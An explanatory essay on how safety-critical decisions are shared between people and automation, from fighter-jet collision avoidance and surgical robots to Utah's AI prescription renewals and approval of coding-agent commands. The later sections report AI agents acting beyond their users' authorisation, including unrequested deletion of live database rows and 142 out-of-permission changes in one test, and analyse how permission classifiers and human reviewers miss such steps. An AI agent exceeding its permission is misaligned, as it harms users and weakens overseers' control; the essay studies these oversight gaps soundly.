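An aircraft can't stop in mid-air. In 2014 the United States Air Force began equipping its F-16 fighters with automatic ground-collision avoidance. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, it rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and then returns control to the pilot. On a training flight in 2016, a student lost consciousness during a hard turn and could not have approved a recovery, but the system pulled his aircraft out of its dive.

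The designers made the system wait until an attentive pilot would already have pulled up, because needless interventions would interfere with low flying and lead pilots to distrust it. Pilots can also override it. The system hands back control without the reset usually required, but it can calculate when the aircraft is clear of the ground, much as the scanner can establish that a zone is empty. Keeping control for longer would also create new dangers.

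The laboratory has milder versions of the problem. If the arm halts while a rack of frozen samples is on the bench, the samples thaw. If the agent stops everything during a reaction that gives off heat, it also stops the cooling pump, and the vessel may boil over. The designer has to choose a safe state for each step in advance. For example, the arm might return the frozen rack to the freezer before stopping, but if a person is in the way, it should stop at once and let the samples thaw.

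### How much time does a person need?

The robot arm and the fighter aircraft both leave a person too little time to respond. Nuclear engineers have formal rules for this problem. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 specifies how much time a safety analysis must allow for operators to work out what has happened and then act. If the plant needs protection sooner than that, the protection must start automatically. Germany has a simpler rule that designers may not rely on operators in the first 30 minutes after an accident begins.

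Most operators would respond much faster than this, but the rules have to cover a crew that faces dozens of alarms at once and misunderstands them at first.

The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 shows that such a crew can also undo a correct automatic action. A stuck valve was letting cooling water escape from the reactor, and emergency pumps started automatically to replace it. The operators had the authority to override the pumps, but they mistakenly thought there was too much water and reduced the flow, and part of the core melted. American plants have since given operators explicit conditions to check before they reduce emergency cooling. A restart button for the biologist's arm needs a similar safeguard, such as a location from which she can see the whole area.

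When there is a little more time, the machine can give the person the first chance to act. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) give the example of a car that alerts an inattentive driver early and brakes only if the driver doesn't respond (*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*). Their method builds a simplified model of the driver from a simulation of human thinking, then calculates whether the car can prevent a collision whatever the modelled driver does. Any guarantee this gives covers only behaviour included in the model, and they have tried the method only on a simplified driving scenario.

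The heated vessel in the laboratory suits this arrangement. Suppose an alarm sounds at 80 °C, damage begins at 90 °C, and the temperature is rising by 2 degrees a minute. The biologist has five minutes to respond, which is plenty if she is in the next room but not if she is at lunch. With an automatic cut-out at 88 °C, she would have four minutes to choose a gentler remedy. If she hadn't acted by then, the cut-out would switch off the heat. The designer should plan for the slowest response that is at all likely, because she may take much longer than average when she is out of the building.

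Other researchers propose adjusting the division continuously. In *Robust control barrier function-based shared control for cognitive-physical human-robot collaboration* (2026), a robot takes over more of the control as the operator's attention falls. It also enforces limits on speed and on its distance from obstacles, even if the operator tries to break them. The researchers tested this only in simulation, where attention is a number in the model. In a real laboratory, the robot would have to estimate attention, and if it guessed too low, it could take control from someone who was concentrating.

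### Hazards that sensors don't measure

A fast reaction helps little if the sensors don't measure what makes a step dangerous. A scanner can measure how far the biologist is from the arm, but not whether a collaborator still needs the tubes the arm is carrying. Discarding them isn't urgent either, since the rack can stay where it is until she has made a phone call. The ordinary rule of giving the safety-critical decision to the person is right in this case.

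This agrees with the rule about stopping and restarting. The tubes are already in a safe state while they are in the rack, and discarding them ends that state. The software can hold the rack indefinitely, but only the biologist should release it for disposal.

The two considerations, time and context, give four combinations.

| | Sensors measure the hazard | The hazard depends on context |
|---|---|---|
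| Seconds to act | The machine acts alone, as when someone walks up to the arm | Neither can be relied on, so the designer removes the hazard beforehand |
| Minutes or hours to act | The machine alerts the person and acts if she doesn't respond, as with the vessel | The machine waits and the person decides, as with the tubes |

For some hazards, a person can supply the necessary knowledge in advance, and the machine can then respond within seconds. Suppose the cut-out at 88 °C was chosen for a vessel of water, and today the biologist fills it with ether, which boils at about 35 °C and catches fire easily. The thermometer still works, but the limit is too high. She can't watch the vessel all afternoon, but she can lower the limit before the heating starts, and the cut-out can enforce it.

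This doesn't work if nobody can predict when the danger will arise. Suppose the arm sometimes carries an uncapped needle, and the safety controller can't detect this. The contact limits that protect the biologist from a plastic rack won't protect her from the needle, and she may not notice it before she reaches in. A quicker sensor or a more attentive supervisor would help less than a rule that the arm carries only capped needles, enforced by a holder that fits no other kind.

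## How is medical work divided step by step?

People now share medical work such as knee replacement and prescription renewal with machines, and the published arrangements show who plans, approves and carries out each step, and who can stop it. When a surgeon saws bone to fit an artificial knee, a robot can measure how close the blade is to the limit of the cut, because that limit has a position in space. The danger in renewing a prescription for a blood thinner may be a nosebleed that the patient hasn't mentioned to anyone.

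### Levels of surgical autonomy

Yang and colleagues (2017) proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* compares such surgical levels with the better-known levels for self-driving cars. At level 0, the robot only follows the surgeon's commands. At level 1, it guides or restrains the tool while the surgeon keeps continuous control. At level 2, it carries out a specific task that the surgeon starts, such as a row of stitches where she has marked. At level 3, the robot draws up plans itself, and the surgeon chooses or approves one before the robot carries it out. At level 4, it makes medical decisions under a surgeon's oversight, and at level 5, it needs no surgeon.

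*Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, a review that applies the scale, gives no real example of level 4. It describes a hypothetical robot that removes a tumour and revises its plan as new data come in.

Like Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels, the scale gives a whole system one number, so it doesn't show which steps of an operation a person still controls.

### Cutting bone inside a boundary

Surgeons already use level 1 robots, such as Stryker's Mako, to replace knees and hips. Before a knee operation, software builds a model of the joint from a scan, and the surgeon adjusts the position of the implant and approves the plan. In the operating theatre, she attaches trackers to the bones and touches points on them with a probe so the software can align the model with the real knee. She then moves a saw held by the robot arm, which resists when the blade reaches the edge of the approved cut. This boundary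 is a virtual fixture. She decides when to cut and how fast, and the blade stops when she releases the trigger.

Cobb and colleagues (2006) tested an earlier robot of this type, the Acrobot, in a small randomised trial on 28 knees. They measured alignment, which the boundary is supposed to improve. Every knee in the robot group ended up within 2 degrees of the planned alignment, compared with 40 percent of those that surgeons cut with conventional tools, but the robot operations took longer.

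Like the pipette's guide, the boundary can end up in the wrong place, for instance if someone knocks a tracker loose. The surgeon would notice a cut that was far off, but probably not one that was off by 3 degrees, since surgeons working by eye were often off by more than 2 degrees.

Other robots move the cutting tool themselves. *Innovation in gastrointestinal surgery* reports that ROBODOC hollowed out the thigh bone for a hip implant more effectively than human hands. *Updates in Urologic Robot Assisted Surgery* describes Aquablation, a treatment that removes prostate tissue with a jet of water. A person plans the operation on images, and the robot completes it on its own. In both cases, the person applies their judgement when planning the operation, before the robot starts cutting.

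### Stitching and cutting soft tissue

A plan made from a scan stays accurate for bone because bone is rigid. Soft tissue is harder to plan for. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* lists some of the reasons: breathing moves the organs, the bowel contracts by itself, tissue changes shape, and different organs can have similar textures. A robot operating on soft tissue therefore has to keep looking and correcting.

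The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot, or STAR, sews two cut ends of bowel together. In the version that Saeidi and colleagues tested in 2022, the robot generated possible stitch plans, a human operator chose one, and the robot sewed the stitches. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* places STAR at level 3 for this reason. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that in four pigs, STAR was more consistent than expert surgeons in needle placement, stitch spacing and the amount of tissue each stitch took in.

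Even a consistent robot can misplace stitches. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that in living animals STAR placed 66 percent of stitches correctly at the first attempt, with an average of 0.34 hesitations per stitch, or about seven in a seam of 20 stitches. These hesitations do little harm if the robot or the operator corrects the needle's position before moving on. An error rate of one in three would be unacceptable in a task where nobody could see the result.

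In *SRT-H* (Kim et al., 2025), published in *Science Robotics*, a robot performed one phase of gallbladder removal on pig organs outside the body. People first exposed the duct and the artery that connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body. The robot then placed clips on each and cut between them, which took 17 tasks. One neural network processes the camera images and issues short instructions in ordinary language, and another turns each instruction into movements. If a movement goes wrong, the first network issues a correction.

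The robot completed the phase on all eight gallbladders without human intervention. This is encouraging, but its true failure rate could still be high, because a robot that failed almost a third of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The organs also didn't bleed or move with breathing, as they would in a live patient.

| Step | Who plans | Who approves | Who executes | Who can stop it |
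|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw bone with a boundary robot | Surgeon, using software | Surgeon | Surgeon moves the saw | Surgeon at any time, robot at the boundary |
| Sew bowel with STAR | Robot | Operator, by choosing a plan | Robot | Operator |
| Clip and cut with SRT-H | Robot, within a phase that people chose | Nobody once the phase has started | Robot | Researchers who are watching |

SRT-H is hard to place on the six-level scale. It performs one bounded part of an operation, like a level 2 robot, but nobody approved its choices during the procedure, so it had more independence than STAR had at level 3.

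In a patient, the worst mistake in this phase would be to cut the main bile duct after mistaking it for the gallbladder's own duct. A surgeon can usually remove a misplaced clip, but a severed bile duct needs a major repair. Sign-off therefore fits most naturally just before the cut, when the surgeon can confirm which tube is which. The other 16 or so tasks could go ahead under observation. Kim and colleagues' experiment involved no patient, so they had no reason to include this pause.

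A robot can also take a supporting role. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluates suture following, in which an assistant manages the loose thread while the surgeon sews, and concludes that this kind of help is feasible. The surgeon keeps the needle and would feel or see a badly held thread almost at once.

### Renewing a prescription in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which an AI system from Doctronic renews prescriptions. State and federal laws don't technically allow software to do this, but Utah waived the requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

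The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which was signed in October 2025 although it is titled a draft, describes how software renews prescriptions. The patient proves her identity through an outside service and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks that the names match, reads the drug and dose, and looks for a newer prescription in Surescripts, a network that holds dispensing records. It then asks about the drug's purpose and effectiveness, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers satisfy its guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not prescribe a new drug or change a dose.

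A case goes to a physician if Surescripts shows a different dose or schedule, if information conflicts, if the patient may have a complication from the drug, or if the case exceeds a preset complexity threshold. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

Physicians review less as the trial proceeds. Under the original agreement, they check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after the pharmacy receives it. From then on, they check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

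| Step | Who plans | Who approves | Who executes | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a drug or change its dose | Clinician | Clinician | Pharmacist dispenses | Clinician, pharmacist or patient |
| Check identity and current prescription | Software | Nobody | Software | Software, if details don't match |
| Ask about symptoms and other medicines | Software | Nobody | Software and patient | Patient, by asking for a physician |
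| Renew in phase one | Software | Physician, beforehand | Pharmacist dispenses | Physician, pharmacist or patient |
| Renew in phase two | Software | Software, with every case reviewed later | Pharmacist dispenses | Pharmacist or patient |
| Renew in phase three | Software | Software, with a sample reviewed later | Pharmacist dispenses | Pharmacist or patient |

The office has since tightened the requirements for moving to phase two. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is an improvement because, under the old rule, 250 renewals of mostly allergy pills and blood-pressure tablets could have ended advance review for blood thinners too. But 250 prescriptions is still a small sample for finding rare mistakes. If one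 renewal in 1,000 contained a dangerous error, reviewers would have only a 22 percent chance of encountering at least one in a group before advance review stopped.

### Which drugs are on the list

The agreement lists 192 entries, including common drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes, depression, asthma and contraception. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says the list excludes controlled substances, injectable drugs, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

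The last exclusion is applied loosely. The list omits warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose depends on regular blood tests, but includes metformin, even though the memorandum gives kidney tests as an example of information relevant to metformin. The memorandum also proposes blood tests for several drugs on the list.

For example, a patient taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would need a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a visit to a physician at day 90. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, would first answer questions about bruising, blood in the urine and planned operations. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. These patients would also need current laboratory values and regular visits. The software could never renew a short course of steroids by itself.

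These proposals would replace a yes-or-no list with a set of conditions, which suits the drugs better. Renewing apixaban is reasonable for a patient with recent kidney tests and no bleeding, but not if the decision is based only on a bottle label. The memorandum also recommended removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and the office has removed it, along with butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills.

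The software often works without the patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which prescriptions a pharmacy filled, but may not show a failing kidney, a recent pregnancy or a doctor's note about stopping the drug. The office considered requiring either the record or a telehealth appointment, but recommended that Doctronic only encourage patients to accept one of them and note why any decline. This was partly because a requirement could shut out patients with no regular doctor, who by one estimate are 22 percent of Utah's adults.

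### What the first five months showed

In phase one of Utah's AI prescription refill pilot, Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and sent the other 28 percent to a physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* both report these percentages, from results published in May 2026.

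For every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

| Software's decision | First physician agreed | First physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (72) | 66 | 6, who wanted more information |
| Send to a physician (28) | 19 | 9, who thought it overly cautious |

A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned and agreed with the software on about two thirds of them. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician accepted it raises agreement from 91 to 97 percent. This method can only raise the figure, because no one gave a similar second review to the renewals the first physician accepted. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, describes the result as clinicians agreeing with the software as often as they agreed with each other.

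The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged the cases from the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new medicine, the software and both physicians could agree on a renewal that was wrong. The sample was small, and the percentages don't measure how patients fared afterwards. The state has started an independent evaluation.

About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it knew of no serious safety incidents. In its own analysis, Doctronic rated the risk from disagreements between the software and physicians as "minor-to-moderate" at most. An outside team that tested the system by attacking it found possible weaknesses, though the office thinks the safeguards make harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office also had no robust evidence of benefits.

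If the 3 percent of renewals that neither physician accepted were typical, about 300 of 10,000 renewals in phase three would be questionable. A review of 5 to 10 percent of renewals would include only 15 to 30 of them. Sampling can show that the system is getting worse, but it misses most individual mistakes.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals where it has been overly cautious. The state says it isn't in a hurry. That seems right, because a needless referral usually means some waiting for the patient, and no one can tell from the published figures how many bad renewals a looser setting would let through.

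### Clinicians' objections and the replies

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the trial immediately. It argued that every renewal needs a fresh judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without this judgement a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years. The board also objected that the state had told it about the agreement only after the system was live.

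State officials refused the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They pointed out that practising clinicians had reviewed the plan, that the software asks about the matters the board listed, and that a physician was still approving every renewal. Physician approval addresses the board's objection only for phase one. The objection is strongest for phase three, when most renewals will reach a pharmacy without a physician reading them.

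Other clinicians give examples of what a conversation or an examination adds. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar, told Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* that a patient who comes for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician then works out whether the drug caused it. An objection in Drug Topics (2026) is that a pharmacist can take a patient's blood pressure before renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but the software can't. The American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for safeguards that preserve physicians' oversight.

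These objections resemble Bainbridge's, because a renewal is also an occasion on which someone notices how the patient is doing.

Proponents reply that many renewals never involved such an occasion. A memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes clinicians who approve queues of requests with little individual review, and telehealth companies that renew drugs for patients they have never met. Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. The office also cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because patients don't take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30 percent of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, but these include cost, which faster renewals wouldn't solve.

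The comparison helps proponents most when the patient would otherwise get no medicine, and is weaker when her own doctor would have checked her blood pressure. The office concedes that pharmacists and emergency doctors can see the patient in person, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the trial covers. An emergency refill also covers a short gap, while Doctronic can issue repeated 90-day renewals, up to a limit.

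Responsibility is also disputed. Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, but in the later phases that physician may have approved only the protocol. Doctronic claimed in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and in May the office proposed deleting the clause. The office now says that companies in its trials may not broadly disclaim liability and must have insurance or insure themselves. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, but the health-law professor Michelle Mello said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts haven't yet settled whether the company bears the responsibility a doctor would.

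### Errors that appear in seconds and errors that appear in weeks

When STAR misplaces a needle, the operator and the robot's cameras can both detect the mistake within seconds. A poor prescription renewal is harder to notice because the pills look normal. If a patient's kidneys begin to fail in the second week of a 90-day supply, she may feel nothing, and the software may not question her again for eleven weeks. The blood tests that the state proposed would help detect the problem sooner, roughly as the cameras help detect a misplaced stitch.

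The contrast isn't complete, because a join in the bowel can look sound and still leak days later. Saeidi and colleagues therefore observed their pigs for a week.

When harm develops slowly, a later review can still prevent most of it. A physician who reads a prescription renewal the next day can call the pharmacy or the patient before the patient has taken more than a tablet or two. Reviewing afterward is therefore defensible for many blood-pressure drugs, but it would be useless for the cut that separates a gallbladder. The later reviewer also needs evidence that the software lacked, such as a test result or a call to the patient, because rereading the same answers will mostly lead to the same decision.

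Refusing to act can also harm the patient in prescribing, which it rarely does when a robot is suturing. The robot can usually hold still while a surgeon thinks, but a patient with two apixaban tablets left can't wait a week, because her risk of stroke rises when she stops taking them. A safe default for her might be a short supply and an urgent appointment, rather than either a 90-day supply or a refusal.

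Utah has since expanded from renewals to first-time prescriptions. In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering acne prescriptions that software writes after scanning the patient's face (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State*, 2026). Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they are issued, the next 400 patients' in weekly checks afterwards, and then at least 10 percent each month. Mello had warned that once a state accepts such a system, its role may grow without equal scrutiny. Nolla's software makes the diagnosis, which Doctronic's is not allowed to do. But it can prescribe only eight topical treatments, and their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. Patients can see these themselves and stop the treatment.

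## How often do people catch a dangerous step when asked to approve it?

In a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, people who had to approve a coding agent's commands stopped only 13.6 percent of the dangerous ones. The earlier calculation about discarding the biologist's samples used an invented figure of 90 percent for the share of wrong steps a reviewer stops, which may be far too high.

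### What an approval rate leaves out

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts (93 percent in an earlier engineering article) and takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. Many probably do, but the approval rate can't show it, because most requests are safe and a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them.

Take two reviewers who each handle 10,000 requests, 10 of them dangerous.

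| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests refused | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Safe requests refused | 290 | 300 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

People also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to danger, such as changing their minds about the task. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but they may simply prefer another approach.

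By June 2026, almost half the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover everything run through a programming language such as Python, which comes close to allowing any command. 62 percent of users had tried bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Evidently many people find the prompts not worth answering, but these figures don't measure what they would catch if they did answer.

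### One planted command for each tester

To measure how often people catch dangerous requests, an experimenter has to know which requests are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

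The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, while the auto-mode classifier blocked 937, or 89 percent. The post also gives the number of disagreements, which readers can use to work out the rest of the table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command and either could block it, they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 15 percent of the commands that the classifier caught, but just 5 percent of those it missed. The commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to use a person as a backup.

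Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two rates come from different people. Anthropic doesn't report how the vendor chose when to swap in the command, or how many testers saw it late. If the testers who clicked fastest reached 50 prompts soonest, haste may explain part of the drop.

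Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Shorter sessions would help a little, but they wouldn't raise the catch rate to the 90 percent in the earlier example.

### Would the owner of a real system do better?

With 1,053 testers, the margin of error on the 13.6 percent is about two percentage points either way. But the testers may not have behaved like people with something to lose, since none of them had their own code at risk and paid testers may want to finish quickly. The owner of a live database has a stronger motive to read a request, and may see at once that a command has nothing to do with her task. The post also doesn't report how well the testers understood shell commands. A tester who didn't know what a command did could have read it in full and still approved it.

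Other features of the study probably made the testers' job easier. They knew someone was evaluating them, and the planted command was clearly dangerous and written out in full. Real mistakes are often subtler, and some don't appear in the request at all. Owners of real systems probably catch more than 13.6 percent of blatant commands, but we can't estimate how much more from this study.

Anthropic designed the study and sells the product that did well in it. It also benefits if customers let Claude run longer without supervision. An outside vendor recorded the answers, which guards against biased scoring but not against a favourable choice of commands.

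The post omits how many safe commands each side blocked in the study, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. An earlier Anthropic test partly fills this gap. Among 10,000 ordinary tool calls by the company's staff, auto mode blocked only 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It also missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user authorised, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

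The company also used a model to grade real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. The model assessed how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

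These percentages are hard to interpret because they are shares of flagged sessions. Suppose six sessions in each mode contain serious harm and the pipeline flags all twelve. If it flags 95 manual sessions in total and 250 auto-mode sessions, the shares are 6.3 and 2.4 percent, even though neither mode is safer. People also choose their own mode, and those who choose manual approval may be working on more delicate systems. The result fits the tester study but would be weak evidence on its own.

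In the earlier article, Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The tester study doesn't contradict this, because it measured how people review when nobody has told them to look for danger. The post reports no group told to check each command.

### An independent test with an 81 percent miss rate

The classifier did far worse when researchers outside the company tested it. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code in auto mode 128 system-administration requests to delete old code branches, cancel jobs on a shared computer, restart services or clear out stored files. Every request made the user's general aim clear, but the researchers varied how precisely it identified the target, how many targets it covered, and how much damage a mistake could do.

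For example, one request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also held similarly named jobs the user had no right to cancel. Fixed rules about the owner, the ticket number and the part of the system determined which targets the agent was allowed to act on.

The agent attempted 253 changes, 142 of which affected something outside its permission. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 through, a miss rate of 81 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 74 to 87), and blocked 20 percent of the safe changes. Counting only the 160 changes that the classifier evaluated, it missed 70 percent of the risky ones and blocked 32 percent of the safe ones.

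| Test set | Dangerous cases | Share that auto mode missed |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, clearly dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 1,053 | 11% |
| Real actions beyond the user's permission (Anthropic) | 52 | 17% |
| Ambiguous administration requests (Ji and colleagues) | 142 | 81% |

The gap arose mainly because some dangerous commands can be recognized only in context. A command that wipes a disk looks alarming in any session, but cancelling a job is routine if the job is yours and harmful if it is a colleague's. The two cancel commands may differ by only a few characters, so a reviewer has to know who owns the job. That information normally appears only in the search results that Anthropic withholds from the classifier.

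Ji and colleagues also deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which happens less often in ordinary work. They stress that their figure isn't directly comparable with the 17 percent, and that the difference doesn't mean Anthropic's measurement was wrong.

A team can't estimate its own risk from either number alone, because the risk depends on what share of its dangerous steps are ambiguous. If one in ten were ambiguous and the rest resembled the planted commands, the classifier would miss about 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 81 = 18 percent of the dangerous steps. If half were ambiguous, it would miss 46 percent.

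The 81 percent is also an average over four kinds of task, one of which, clearing out stored files, supplied 84 of the 142 risky changes. Auto mode missed 93 percent of those, and 64 percent (37 of 58) of the risky changes in the other three. The classifier was stricter where a mistake could do more damage. It missed 75 percent of risky changes there, compared with 88 percent elsewhere, but it also blocked 35 percent of safe changes, compared with 9 percent elsewhere.

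Overall, the agent completed 33 percent of the tasks safely in auto mode, compared with 30 percent when it ran in bypass mode.

The researchers tested a single Claude model, once per request, on simulated systems. Another Claude model judged whether each change was safe, and a human checker agreed with it in 44 of 50 cases. They ran the test in April, before Anthropic announced a hardened classifier in August, so the current version may do better.

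The test had no human reviewers, so it can't show that manual approval would have worked better. It might have, because the user knows which jobs are hers. If the request displayed the owner's name, she could spot a mistake that the classifier can't detect. But given the tester study, we can't assume she would look.

### Complacency and automation bias

Psychologists described this sort of inattention long before coding agents existed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, covers two forms of it. Complacency is checking a machine too little because it usually works, and automation bias is following its advice instead of weighing the evidence oneself.

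The biologist would be complacent if she never looked in the freezer because the inventory software had raised no warning. She would show automation bias if she agreed to the agent's proposal to discard rack 12 even though her own notebook listed it as one to keep. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues draw a similar distinction between responses to missing advice and responses to incorrect advice in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*. A request for approval is closer to advice, since an agent that asks to run a command is in effect recommending it.

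In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Permission prompts usually arrive in those conditions, while the programmer is thinking about something else. They also found that both experts and novices become complacent, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. This suggests that experienced engineers aren't immune, though they would at least understand the commands.

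More automation may make people perform worse when the machine fails. A 2014 meta-analysis pooled 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. At a higher degree, the machine did more within a stage of the task or took over later stages, such as choosing what to do. The meta-analysis used rank correlations between the degree of automation and performance, where 1 means that performance always rose with automation and −1 that it always fell. The average correlation was 0.51 while the machine worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to do the task by hand.

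The harm appeared to be greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. Among experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. An agent that asks for approval is already past this point, because it has chosen the action and the person only has to agree.

That −0.90 is less reliable than it looks because it appears to rest on just two experiments, and some of the analysts had worked on both. Only nine of the 18 experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The method used only the rank order of the results, so it can't show how large the harm was.

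Researchers disagree about what such experiments are good for. Kaber was concerned that individual studies show inconsistent trends. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the meta-analysis's selection criteria reasonable, but they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from experimental data. They therefore prefer to derive design principles inductively. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, defends the trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure, arguing that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others answers some of Kaber's concerns.

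The older experiments also differ from approving an agent's steps in a more basic way. In those experiments, the automation stopped working and people had to take over. When an agent makes a wrong request, the reviewer gets no sign of failure because the request looks like all the others. The tester study is therefore closer evidence, despite its faults, and the older research is more useful for explaining the result than for predicting its size.

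### One dangerous request in 1,000

Even a conscientious reviewer has a hard job if dangerous requests are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous and the biologist handles 50 a day. She will see a dangerous one about every 20 working days, with a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 60. If each request takes her half a minute, she will review requests for more than eight hours, on average, for each dangerous one she sees.

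The supervisor's suspicions will also nearly always be wrong. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and she is good at the job, suspecting 90 percent of dangerous requests and only 3 percent of safe ones. In 1,000 requests, she will on average be right 0.9 times and wrong 30 times. Because only about one alarm in 34 is real, she learns to ignore her doubts, even though a correct one may save the samples.

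The robot operators in Lin and colleagues' experiment caught nearly all the errors, but they faced at least one in every trial. Anthropic's testers each faced a dangerous command within a single session, so they too probably encountered danger more often than this biologist.

At the testers' catch rate, the supervisor would stop fewer than two of the 12 or 13 dangerous requests she sees in a year and approve the other 11 or so. She might not find out that some of those were dangerous for months, if ever, which makes it hard to learn from them.

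A low catch rate also changes which steps are worth asking about. In the earlier discard example, sign-off saves about $27 at a catch rate of 13.6 percent, compared with $180 at 90 percent. That is still well above the $2 cost of asking, but about $173 of the expected $200 loss remains, so the laboratory needs another way to protect the tubes.

The answer reverses for a step that goes wrong once in 1,000 times, with the same possible loss of $10,000. A reviewer who catches 90 percent of errors saves $9 per request on average, while one who catches 13.6 percent saves $1.36, which is less than the cost of interrupting her.

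## What changes when errors are harder to see?

Anthropic's testers could see the dangerous commands in full, but many errors don't appear in the request at all. If the biologist's robot is going to skip a tube while relabelling the rack, the agent's request looks the same as it would if nothing were going to go wrong, so a careful supervisor would approve it as readily as a careless one.

### Before, during and after a step

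A supervisor has three chances to notice an error. Before the step, she can catch it if it is visible in the request. During the step, she can catch it if she is watching and can stop the machine soon enough. Afterwards, she needs some signal of the failure while there is still time to limit the harm.

| Error | In the request | While it happens | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot drops a tube | No, because the plan was to hold it | Yes, to anyone in the room | Yes, the tube is on the floor |
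| The gripper closes off centre, and the supervisor sees it through a remote camera | Only if the request shows the planned grip | Perhaps, since one camera shows depth poorly | Yes if the tube slips out, no if a loose grip happens to hold |
| The agent enters 41 in the results database instead of 14 | Only if the reviewer has the instrument's reading | No, because it takes milliseconds | Perhaps never, since 41 is a plausible result |

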